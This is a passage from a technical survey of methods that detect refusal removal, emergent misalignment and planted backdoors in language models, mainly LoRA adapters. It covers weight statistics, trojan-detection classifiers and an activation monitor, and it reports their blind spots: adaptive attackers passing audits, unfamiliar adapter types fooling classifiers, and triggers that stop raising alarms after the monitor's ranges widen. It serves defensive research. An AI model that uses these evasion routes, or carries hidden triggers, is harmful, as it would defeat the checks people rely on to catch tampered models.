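The audit's first signal, computed from the weights, is the share of ΔW's squared norm that lies in its strongest direction (1 divided by the stable rank), averaged over the writer matrices in the middle third of the layers. An exact rank-one edit scores 1.0, whereas the ordinary fine-tune that Altaf measured scored 0.042. The second signal, computed from the model's activations, is how well the refusal direction still separates harmful from harmless prompts, relative to the base checkpoint.

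Hurtado tested the audit on 57 public models without refusals and 37 harmless fine-tunes and merges. The last two columns of the table give the results of setting the threshold on some model families and applying it to another.

| Signal | AUC | Detected in a new family | False positive rate in a new family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Internal activity | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
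| Both combined | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |

The false positive rates are rough estimates because they come from only 37 harmless models. Merges seemed more likely to be wrongly flagged than plain fine-tunes. At the threshold set on the full sample, the combined audit wrongly flagged 2 of 9 merges and 3 of 26 fine-tunes.

The weight signal detects a concentrated edit, whatever its purpose. When Hurtado took a model without refusals and trained it to refuse again, the model refused every harmful request in the test, but its weight signal was still 1.0. Hurtado also checked whether the strongest left singular vector matched the refusal direction, but this did not make the audit more specific, because training a model to refuse more also changes the weights along that direction. The 37 harmless models included none with strengthened refusals, so the audit would probably raise more false alarms on a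 collection that included some.

The audit can still work if the auditor uses the wrong base checkpoint by mistake. When Hurtado compared an edited Qwen3 chat model with the pretrained model instead of the chat model it came from, the weight signal fell from 1.0 to 0.77, still high enough for detection. But the audit fails if the supposed base has also lost its refusals. It also failed against an adaptive attacker in a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the altered model looked harmless on both signals but gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful prompts.

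Internal activity alone is a weaker guide. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) scanned 14 models, including two that their publishers described as abliterated. Without a baseline, the scan flagged the abliterated Llama model but passed the Gemma one. Messenger says that comparing Gemma's refusal direction with a trusted copy's reveals the edit, but the reported similarity of 0.84 is above the scanner's pass mark of 0.8. With or without a baseline, the scanner missed a fine-tune that complied with 97% of harmful requests. On Hurtado's collection, the baseline comparison had an AUC of 0.66.

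### Misbehaviour from narrow training

In the second case, nobody chooses the direction in advance. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also said that AI should enslave humans and gave violent or illegal advice in reply to innocent questions. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment, and training on secure code did not produce it.

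This behaviour is almost the reverse of what refusal removal produces. The models usually still refuse openly harmful requests, but they offer harmful ideas that nobody asked for. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests do not show the same broad misbehaviour.

Most studies measure the effect with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence, which excludes nonsense.

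Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a single rank-one LoRA adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. They also produced the effect in models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Betley and colleagues give a misalignment rate of up to 40% for these three datasets, but this figure is not specific to the rank-one adapter.

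In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code at rank one and at several higher ranks. They measured the rates from 800 answers at each rank.

| Rank of the adapter | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 93% |

Full fine-tuning on the same data gave a misalignment rate of 0.3%. Models trained at higher ranks often replied in code, which could have hidden some misalignment, but the rate among coherent prose answers also fell, from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity for the model to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a general "misaligned persona" already in the model.

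The weights offer some support for this. In the chat model, the LoRA update from insecure code was 3.7 times as strong along the persona direction as a random update of the same norm. The ratio was 1.7 for LoRA on secure code and 1.4 for full fine-tuning on insecure code. An auditor could check whether an update is concentrated along the persona direction, but would first need an estimate of that direction, which Drake and Eberstadt obtained from models that were already misaligned. Rank alone would not help, since harmless adapters can also have rank one.

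### The dispute over robustness

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reran the rank-one setup on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice, alternating between bad advice and good, and the misalignment appeared again. About 40 examples of good advice realigned the model, and later bad advice no longer affected it, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the realigned model again.

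Rao and colleagues also looked for the sudden turn in the adapter's direction that Turner and colleagues had linked to the start of misalignment. They saw a spike at about step 200 in the first round of training, but it did not coincide with a change in behaviour and did not recur in later rounds. They accept that the effect exists but conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how robust it is. Their evidence comes from one model and mainly one dataset.

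The measured rates are also open to question. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, fine-tuned models on harmless aesthetic and scatological preferences. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% and 4.5% counted as misaligned, about as many as some studies report after training on insecure code. A rate of 5% is therefore hard to interpret without a control. Drake and Eberstadt used secure code as a control. In their repeated runs at rank 32, training on insecure code produced 3.4% misaligned answers, compared with about 0.1% for secure code.

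Larger comparisons suggest that the effect is real. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out items from the training domain. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. Domingues and colleagues share some of the critics' concerns, since a single misalignment rate depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-offs. Models with nearly the same overall rate also misbehaved in quite different ways.

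In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found the effect in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, using a good and a bad answer to every prompt. Training on good answers from almost any topic or task brought misalignment close to zero. This is compatible with Rao and colleagues' corrected result that a realigned model could become misaligned again.

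There is strong evidence that bad answers in one area can cause misbehaviour in others. The evidence is much weaker on how quickly that misbehaviour can be reversed and on whether a visible change in the weights marks its onset. Fewer experiments support the effect at rank one, and the results depend on the model and data. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated their insecure-code test on the 14-billion- and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

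### Size of the edit and size of the effect

The effect of a rank-one change depends heavily on how the rest of the network uses the change's output direction. In Hurtado's results, removing the refusal direction from one model led to unsafe answers on 75% of harmful prompts, while removing a direction perpendicular to it led to none. The weight signal was 1.0 in both cases.

Drake and Eberstadt found that full fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity about 1.75 times as far as the rank-one adapter did, but produced almost no misaligned answers. They also tried full fine-tuning with a penalty on moving far from the original weights, and concluded that the structure of the update matters here, not its norm. The result does not hold for all data, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the same model's answers misaligned.

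A larger change along a harmful direction does not always produce more misalignment. Some experiments add a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, without changing the weights. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), misalignment rose with the strength of the added vector while the answers stayed fluent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested a wider range and found the most misalignment at moderate strength. At a strength of 1, few answers were misaligned and coherence averaged 94 out of 100. At a strength of 5, only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count.

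### Why ordinary tests find these changes more easily

A rank-one change can cause general misbehaviour if its right singular vector v matches something present in most inputs, because the change is then active in most conversations. If v matches only a rare pattern, the same change to the output could work as a backdoor. The two edits can have the same rank and norm and alter the same number of weights, but a tester who only talks to the model is much more likely to notice the first.

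In the rank-one run on Qwen2.5-32B, 10.4% of the model's answers were misaligned. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer in n answers is 1 − 0.896ⁿ, which passes 95% at n = 28. If a backdoor always worked but its trigger appeared in only one ordinary prompt in a million, a tester would need about 3 million prompts for the same chance of seeing it. Refusal removal is even easier to find than misalignment, because the tester already knows what to ask.

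Emergent misalignment can also depend on an instruction in the prompt. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three models on bad medical advice in which every prompt asked for the answer to be placed between two tags. When the usual questions included that instruction, 12.2–22.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.0–1.0% without it. The trigger was less specific than a typical rare word, since 10–11% of one model's answers were still misaligned when the instruction was reworded. In some cases, misalignment also spread to prompts without the instruction. After training on risky financial advice, 16% of one model's answers to such prompts were misaligned.

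Such a condition can arise by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, as developers might do to dilute bad data. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate rose to 25% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. Models trained on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code could also pass the standard test and still misbehave when the prompt resembled a coding task.

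## Classifiers that sort clean weights from poisoned ones

Weight classifiers look for backdoors without running the model, so the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger. An auditor collects many models known to be clean or poisoned, reduces each one to a list of numbers calculated from its weights, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can then score a model whose status is unknown.

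Many of these classifiers use logistic regression, which multiplies each number x by a learned coefficient w, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(poisoned) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

With a single statistic, w = 2 and b = −3, the classifier gives a model with x = 1 a 0.27 probability of being poisoned and a model with x = 2 a probability of 0.73. The auditor chooses a cut-off and flags every model above it. Researchers often report the AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen poisoned model above a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect classifier.

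### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors, in 2019. It ran as a series of competition rounds. In each round, contestants received labelled models for building a detector, and the organisers tested the detector on models the contestants had not seen. The US standards agency NIST hosted a public leaderboard.

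The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes weight analysis as fast and needing little computing power. It worked best on smaller models when reference models were available. It became much less effective on large, complex models because the traces of a backdoor were no longer statistically significant. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor, needs far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the competition's models grew. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models.

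They also found no sharp boundary between clean and poisoned models. Ordinary training can teach a model false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these in the same way as a planted trigger. A model labelled clean may therefore contain an unintended weakness.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the simplest detectors in the competition. The detector treats every weight as a separate statistic. If the models are fine-tunes of a common base checkpoint, it first subtracts the base weights. It then divides each block of weights by its standard deviation, keeps the 25 most informative blocks, and selects the 1,000 weights that best separate the clean training models from the poisoned ones. Logistic regression on these weights gives the score.

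Subtracting the same base weights from every model helps when combined with dividing by the standard deviation. The standard deviation then reflects the size of the fine-tuning update, instead of mostly reflecting the shared base weights, so dividing by it puts light and heavy fine-tunes on the same scale. Subtraction alone cannot make clean and poisoned models easier to separate, because it moves all the models by the same amount.

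The table gives the AUC in the four rounds where subtraction was possible, along with the best result from any competing method.

| Round and task | Base subtracted | Base not subtracted | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11, image recognition | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

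In two further rounds, the models were game-playing and control systems trained from random weights, so there was no base checkpoint to subtract. The detector's AUCs in these rounds were 1.00 and 0.89.

The exception was round 13, where the detector did no better than guessing. That round's test models differed from its training models in their triggers and in other ways. The only entry with an AUC above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion.

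Selecting 1,000 weights out of many millions can also pick out weights that separate the training models only by chance. With 25 clean and 25 poisoned training models, the best of 10 million unrelated weights would reach an AUC of about 0.9 by chance. Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 training models of the same architecture. In a language round with only about 23 models for each combination of task and architecture, many of the classifiers performed poorly. After they added more training models, the average AUC was 0.77.

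They also tested whether poisoned models have larger weights, as one might expect if a small trigger has to produce a strong reaction. In one image round, the average Frobenius norm separated poisoned models from clean ones no better than chance. A classifier given each block's norm separately reached 64% accuracy, so the norms do contain some information that is lost in the average.

Models trained from random weights pose another problem, because their hidden units can end up in any order and the same weight can play a different role in every model. Huster and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the values in each block from smallest to largest, which raised the AUC from 0.71 to 1.00 on models that classify small photographs and from 0.44 to 0.90 on models that read traffic signs. Models fine-tuned from the same base checkpoint mostly keep their units in the same order, so sorting their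 values discards useful information. In the question-answering round, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81.

### Adapters as a separate file

With a published LoRA adapter, an auditor does not need to subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights, because multiplying the adapter's two thin matrices gives ΔW directly. Adapters also take little compute to train, so it is practical to build the large labelled collections that classifiers need.

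Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built the largest such collection for *PEFTGuard*, training 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters for several language models. Their detector, also called PEFTGuard, is a neural network that takes an adapter's full weight changes as input. It was 99% accurate on adapters for classification and 100% accurate on adapters for text generation. Sun and colleagues also report that it withstood five attempts to disguise poisoned adapters with random noise or with small changes calculated to mislead a classifier.

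PEFTGuard needs a lot of memory because it expands each adapter's thin matrices into full-sized ones. An adapter that changes the query and value projections of Llama-2 7B expands to about a billion numbers, or 4 GiB. Other researchers have therefore tried to summarise each adapter in a few statistics.

### Twenty numbers per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, start from the idea that a backdoor is a very simple task. The adapter only has to learn that a certain trigger calls for a certain response, so this lesson should dominate the update and show up as one unusually strong direction. They measure this with five statistics:

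- the largest singular value of ΔW
- its Frobenius norm
- its concentration, which is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all of them
- its spectral entropy, which measures how evenly the strength is spread over the singular values
- its kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of ΔW are far larger than the rest

To calculate the spectral entropy H, divide each singular value by their sum, so that the resulting shares p add up to 1, and then take

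H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Two updates can have different entropies even if each has four singular values that add up to 10. In a concentrated update, the values might be 7, 1, 1 and 1, so their shares of the total are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first share contributes −0.7 × ln 0.7 = 0.25 and each of the others contributes −0.1 × ln 0.1 = 0.23, for an entropy of 0.94. In an even update, all four shares are 0.25 and the entropy is ln 4 = 1.39, the highest possible for four values.

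| Singular values | Concentration | Spectral entropy | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 7.2 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 5.0 |

Doubling every singular value doubles the norm but leaves the concentration and the entropy unchanged. The entropy therefore measures the shape of the update independently of its size. According to the hypothesis, poisoned adapters should have high concentration and low entropy.

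In the latest version of the paper, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calculate the five statistics for each of the four attention projections (query, key, value and output) in layer 21 alone. This gives each adapter a signature of 20 numbers, and a logistic detector turns the signature into a score. They train and test the detector on adapters for three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and it separates clean adapters from poisoned ones perfectly in all three.

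The first version, from February 2026, added the updates to the four projections together and calculated only five numbers from the sum. Summing can hide a pattern present in just one projection. All 500 adapters were for Llama-3.2-3B. The 400 clean ones came from eight common datasets of instructions, questions, maths problems and code. The other 100 were poisoned, half with rare words as triggers and half with particular phrases or contexts, and the trigger appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples. On a held-out test set, the detector correctly classified 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones, or 97% overall.

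The first version describes one false alarm in 50 as a false positive rate under 2%, but the rate is exactly 2%, and the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. Its worked example is also impossible, because a matrix's Frobenius norm cannot exceed the sum of its singular values. The example adapter's largest singular value is 8.5, or 92% of the sum, so the sum is about 9.2, but the Frobenius norm is given as 12.3. These numbers may only illustrate the calculation, in which case the test results are unaffected.

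The two versions also differ on adapter rank. The first argues that rank 16 is best because a backdoor would blend into the rest of the update at rank 32. In the latest version, clean and poisoned adapters were about as easy to separate at rank 32 as at rank 16. Layer choice mattered far more. On a scale from 0 to 1, separability was 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21.

The signature differs between model families, so an auditor needs a new set of labelled adapters for each family. The first version's detector relied mostly on kurtosis and concentration, but in the latest version the most informative statistic depends on the family. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might spread the change more evenly, but they did not test this.

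### From 1.5 to 7 billion weights

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, compared adapters that differed as little as possible. All of them were trained to recognise prompt injections, which are attempts to slip hostile instructions into a model's input. The poisoned ones were also trained on 3 to 50 extra examples labelled "benign" because they contained a reference to a technical standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". All the adapters in the main comparison had the same rank, number of training steps and other settings.

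Lelle tried 19 statistics. The most successful one on Qwen2.5-1.5B measures how much the size of the weight changes varies across the 196 adapted matrices. It is the standard deviation of the typical change per weight in each matrix, which is the Frobenius norm of ΔW divided by the square root of the number of entries. The table gives the statistic's range in units of 0.0001.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
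|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 4 | 4 |
| Poisoned adapters | 30 | 19 |
| Range for clean adapters | 1.024–1.052 | 0.578–0.632 |
| Range for poisoned adapters | 1.062–1.119 | 0.573–0.642 |
| AUC | 1.000 | 0.645 |

For the model with 1.5 billion weights, every poisoned adapter scored above every clean one. For the model with 7 billion, the two groups' scores overlapped almost completely, and none of the other 18 statistics had an AUC above 0.70 either.

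The random seed explains most of the overlap. In Lelle's experiment, the seed determined the adapter's starting values, the order of the training data and the choice of poisoned examples. On the 7-billion-weight model, adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 0.573 and 0.600 and those trained with seed 2 scored between 0.614 and 0.638, whether or not they were poisoned, so the statistic completely separated the adapters by seed.

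The larger model was also easier to poison. Five poisoned examples had no effect on the smaller model but gave the larger one an average attack success rate of 26%, and 15 examples raised this to 96%. In these experiments, the backdoor left less of a trace in the model where it was more effective.

The perfect result on the smaller model is less reliable than it looks because it depends on only four clean adapters. Lelle set the cut-off at the highest score among them. A fifth clean adapter from the same distribution would have a one in five chance of scoring above that cut-off, so the expected false positive rate is 20%, although Lelle measured zero.

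Neither the cut-off nor the choice of statistic transferred well to other settings. The cut-off for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A separate cut-off could be set for each rank, because an adapter's configuration file records its rank. On Llama-3.2-1B, the AUC of the best statistic fell to 0.56, while several others, such as the average norm, separated the adapters perfectly. But this test had only three clean and three poisoned adapters, so a meaningless statistic would separate them perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten.

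Lelle's results also count against the idea that a backdoor appears as one dominant direction. Measures of concentration had AUCs of about 0.5 to 0.8 on the smaller model, well below those based on norms. Lelle calls the hypothesis decisively rejected, but this slightly overstates the case. The average spectral entropy of the MLP updates had an AUC of 0.92 and was lower in poisoned adapters, as the hypothesis predicts. Lelle also covered every layer and found the largest changes in the MLPs, whereas Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined the attention matrices in one layer.

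Running the adapters worked better. Lelle put a list of possible triggers in front of ordinary prompts and measured how much the answers changed. The cut-off set on the 1.5-billion-weight model correctly sorted all the adapters in smaller tests on the 7-billion-weight model and on Llama. But when the list contained nothing resembling the actual trigger, the test missed some of the weaker backdoors.

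### Attacks that are missing from the training set

An auditor can't collect examples of an attack that nobody has discovered yet. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) therefore trained detectors on some attacks and tested them on others. They used Sun and colleagues' collection, mainly the adapters for Llama-2 7B.

Their own detector, Z-PEFT, uses a much longer signature than the 20-number one. Attention blocks consist of parallel units called heads, and Z-PEFT calculates 16 statistics for each head in each layer, including the eight largest singular values, the spectral entropy and the stable rank. It does this for the query update, the value update and the sum of the two. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each adapter gets 32 × 32 × 3 × 16 = 49,152 numbers, about 1/22,000 as many as PEFTGuard uses. Z-PEFT gets the singular values from the adapter's thin matrices,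 so it never builds the full ones.

The main test used adapters that sort news stories by topic, with four kinds of trigger. For each row of the table, Pitzalis and colleagues trained the detectors on three kinds and tested them on the fourth. The last column shows results for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' first detector, the five-number one.

| Trigger left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Five-number detector |
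|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| Rare words | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| Writing style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |

The comparison is not entirely fair to PEFTGuard, because Pitzalis and colleagues stopped its training after 24 hours, or almost three passes through the data. Z-PEFT finished in half an hour. Even so, PEFTGuard's results are well short of the near-perfect ones that Sun and colleagues reported on most of their collection, so high accuracy on familiar attacks is a poor guide to accuracy on new ones.

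The five-number detector did no better than guessing on average. It also had AUCs of 0.45 on rare words and 0.41 on sentence structure when those attacks were in its training data, so unfamiliar attacks don't explain the result. Five numbers from one layer are apparently not enough to detect poisoning in these adapters. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test the 20-number version.

Z-PEFT is less reliable on some kinds of adapter that were missing from its training data. Trained on a mixture of datasets, attacks, ranks and LoRA variants, it reached an AUC of 0.999 on new adapters of the kinds it had seen. When one attack on an instruction-following model was left out of training, the AUC fell to 0.635. Leaving out a single LoRA variant made almost no difference in four cases out of five. In the fifth, AdaLoRA, which redistributes the rank during training, the AUC was 0.263. A score that far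 below 0.5 means that the detector mostly ranked clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than poisoned ones. Reversing its rankings would give better results, but an auditor could only know this after testing it on labelled AdaLoRA adapters.

Pitzalis and colleagues also report accuracies of 89–97% for the four news attacks, but they chose the cut-off using the actual number of poisoned adapters in the test set, which a real auditor wouldn't know. They did not test adaptive attackers.

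### Backdoors or training recipes

A classifier learns whatever separates the clean models from the poisoned ones in its training set, which may not be the backdoor. If the poisoned models were also trained with a different method, dataset or intensity, the classifier may have learned to recognise that difference instead.

The risk is clearest in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026). Paul trained ten "healthy" adapters with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, and others with DPO on reversed preferences, so that they learned to prefer the worse of two answers. None of the adapters had triggers. A logistic classifier separated the two groups with an AUC of 1.00. But Paul trained no healthy adapters with DPO on correctly ordered preferences, so the classifier could have achieved this result just by detecting DPO.

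A second comparison avoids this problem. Some of the DPO adapters were trained on reversed preferences about harmlessness and others on reversed preferences about helpfulness, with identical settings. The classifier also separated these two groups perfectly, but the test set contained only five adapters, so random scores would have a one-in-ten chance of separating them perfectly. This is some evidence that a classifier can detect what an adapter was trained on from its weights, but not that it can detect harm, because the two groups were also trained on different texts.

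The adapters' behaviour is consistent with this. Those trained against harmlessness complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for the healthy ones. Those trained against helpfulness complied with 15.3%, only slightly more than the healthy ones, yet the classifier labelled them unhealthy just as confidently.

Paul also built adapters without training, by calculating a direction from the model's internal activity and writing it into the adapter. The classifier scored every one of these lower than every DPO adapter, giving an AUC of 0.00. This result may not apply to working adapters, because these left the model unable to write coherent text. Paul concludes that a monitor needs separate calibration for each training method.

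The first Puertolas Merenciano study also leaves open whether a concentrated spectrum is a sign of poisoning or only of narrow training. Its clean adapters were trained on broad datasets, while the poisoned ones also had to learn one narrow habit. A clean adapter that teaches a model to end every reply with a company's name might have the same concentrated spectrum. Among the full fine-tunes that Altaf measured, the most concentrated updates came from training on shuffled Wikipedia text, which contains no backdoor.

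Some evidence also suggests that the classifiers learn something general about backdoors. Z-PEFT recognised four different kinds of trigger it had not seen before, which would be hard if it had only learned features specific to one attack. Huster and colleagues trained small image classifiers with two kinds of trigger pattern. When the weights were sorted, a detector trained on one pattern recognised the other with an AUC of 0.83 to 1.00.

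The latest version of the Puertolas Merenciano study provides the most direct evidence. For the output projection of layer 21 in Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers listed the 20 tokens that the strongest direction of the update promotes most, and looked for words the backdoor makes the model write, such as "HACKED". These words never appeared in the list for clean adapters. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, their average position was 4.75, counting an absence as 21. At 1%, the average was 20.35, so they were almost always absent. A strong backdoor can therefore shape the statistics the detector measures, but a perfect score on weak backdoors must depend on something less visible in the promoted tokens.

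Lelle's experiment comes closest to separating the two explanations, because the clean and poisoned adapters had the same task and settings. The poison left a trace in the weights at the 1.5-billion-weight scale, but at 7 billion the trace was smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. A stricter test would give the clean adapters the same number of extra examples, teaching them a harmless conditional behaviour such as answering in French when the prompt mentions Paris. If a detector flagged those adapters too, it would be detecting conditional behaviour in general, and the auditor would still have to find out which behaviours were malicious.

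### False alarms on a large hub

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues propose their detector for screening whole repositories. Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters, 1 in 1,000 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 97% of the poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. The numbers would be as follows.

| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 1,998 | 97,902 |
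| All | 100,000 | 2,095 | 97,905 |

Only 97 of the 2,095 flagged adapters (4.6%) are poisoned. The rest are false alarms, even though the detector classifies 98% of all adapters correctly. Nobody knows the real proportion of poisoned adapters on public hubs, and if it is below 1 in 1,000, false alarms make up an even larger share of the flagged adapters.

For half of the flagged adapters to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Showing that a detector meets that rate takes a much larger test than any described above. Even with no false alarms, a researcher would need to test about 3,100 clean adapters to be 95% confident that the true rate was that low. The first Puertolas Merenciano study tested 50, and Lelle had four for each Qwen model.

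The screening would still be useful as a first step. It reduces 100,000 adapters to about 2,100 and raises the share of poisoned ones from 0.1% to 4.6%, which may make slower checks practical. If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 70% of the adapters that failed both would be poisoned. Two statistics from the same weights are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because an unusual random seed or training method can distort both. It is better to pair a weight classifier with a test that runs the adapter.

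## Monitoring inputs along the main directions of change

The weight classifiers described above need a large collection of labelled models. *Watch the Weights* describes a monitor that needs only the suspect model, its base checkpoint and some ordinary traffic. Zhong and Raghunathan use the weight difference to pick directions in the residual stream, then check how strongly each input activates them while the model is in use. Each alarm applies to a single input rather than to the model as a whole.

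### How the monitor works

The monitor first subtracts the base checkpoint's weights from the suspect model's in both writer matrices of every layer. It then takes the SVD of each difference and keeps the 20 left singular vectors with the largest singular values. These are the directions in which fine-tuning has most changed what the layer adds to the residual stream. The two matrices together give 40 directions per layer. The monitor skips the last three layers for numerical stability, so in Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers, it follows 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions.

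After this the auditor no longer needs the base checkpoint. As the suspect model runs, the monitor takes the residual stream a after each layer and computes its cosine similarity with each of that layer's directions u:

cos(a, u) = (a·u) / (|a| |u|)

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The monitor first processes ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest similarity for each direction, with separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's. It then flags any input in which at least one token's similarity falls outside the relevant range by more than 0.01. It checks both ends of the range because the sign of each SVD direction is arbitrary.

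Suppose the stream had only two numbers per token, u was (1, 0), and ordinary similarities ran from −0.12 to 0.20. A token with the vector (1, 10) has a similarity of about 0.10 and passes. A token with the vector (3, 4) has a similarity of 3/5 = 0.6, so the monitor flags the input. In Llama-2 7B, whose stream has 4,096 numbers per token, checking all 1,160 directions takes about 4.8 million multiplications per token, less than a thousandth of the number the model performs.

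Zhong and Raghunathan give a simple case in which the strongest direction must capture the new behaviour. If training repeatedly adjusts one matrix on a single fixed input v, each step changes the matrix by an outer product with the same v, and the steps add up to

ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + …)vᵀ

Here η is the learning rate and each g is the gradient of the error with respect to the matrix's output. The total change has rank one, however many steps there are. Real fine-tuning uses many inputs, so this is only a reason to expect the change to be concentrated in a few directions. A backdoor comes fairly close to the single-input case, since every training example with the trigger trains the same behaviour.

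### Why false alarms become rarer

Suppose the monitor has processed n − 1 ordinary inputs and another arrives from the same source. For any one direction, each of the n inputs is equally likely to have the highest similarity, so the new one sets a record with probability 1/n. The same goes for the lowest. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2/n for one direction, and for t directions

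false positive rate ≤ 2t/n

In the main backdoor experiments, Zhong and Raghunathan used 50,000 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and UltraChat. They set the ranges on the first 90% and measured false positives on the rest. With t = 1,160 and n = 45,000, the bound is 2 × 1,160 / 45,000 = 5.2%. Keeping separate ranges for user and model tokens doubles it to 10.3%.

The measured rates were below 1%. The bound sums the false-alarm rates of all the directions as if each flagged different inputs, but one strange input, such as a page of garbled text, probably falls outside many ranges at once. The margin of 0.01 also prevents some alarms. In a longer run on a million conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, the flag rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, as expected from the argument.

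The argument depends on new traffic resembling the old. For one of the test models, the false positive rate was 0.78% on the original mix and 1.3% on 1,000 prompts from another chat collection. The argument also depends on every input widening the ranges, including flagged ones, so a trigger that raises an alarm once may pass unnoticed the next time. An operator could leave flagged inputs out of the ranges until someone reviews them, but similar harmless inputs would then keep raising alarms.

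### Backdoors planted by training

The backdoored test models were all versions of Llama-2 7B that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. Five LoRA models came from a public benchmark, BackdoorLLM. Five more came from a competition to find hidden triggers, which the organisers had planted by poisoning the human feedback used in reinforcement learning. Zhong and Raghunathan trained the full fine-tunes themselves, taking five checkpoints from each of nine runs.

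The table shows the share of triggered inputs that the monitor flagged after processing only the prompt, and after processing both the prompt and the answer. The last two columns show false positive rates on ordinary chats and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged after prompt | Flagged after answer | False positives, chats | False positives, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
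| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% | 0.20% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
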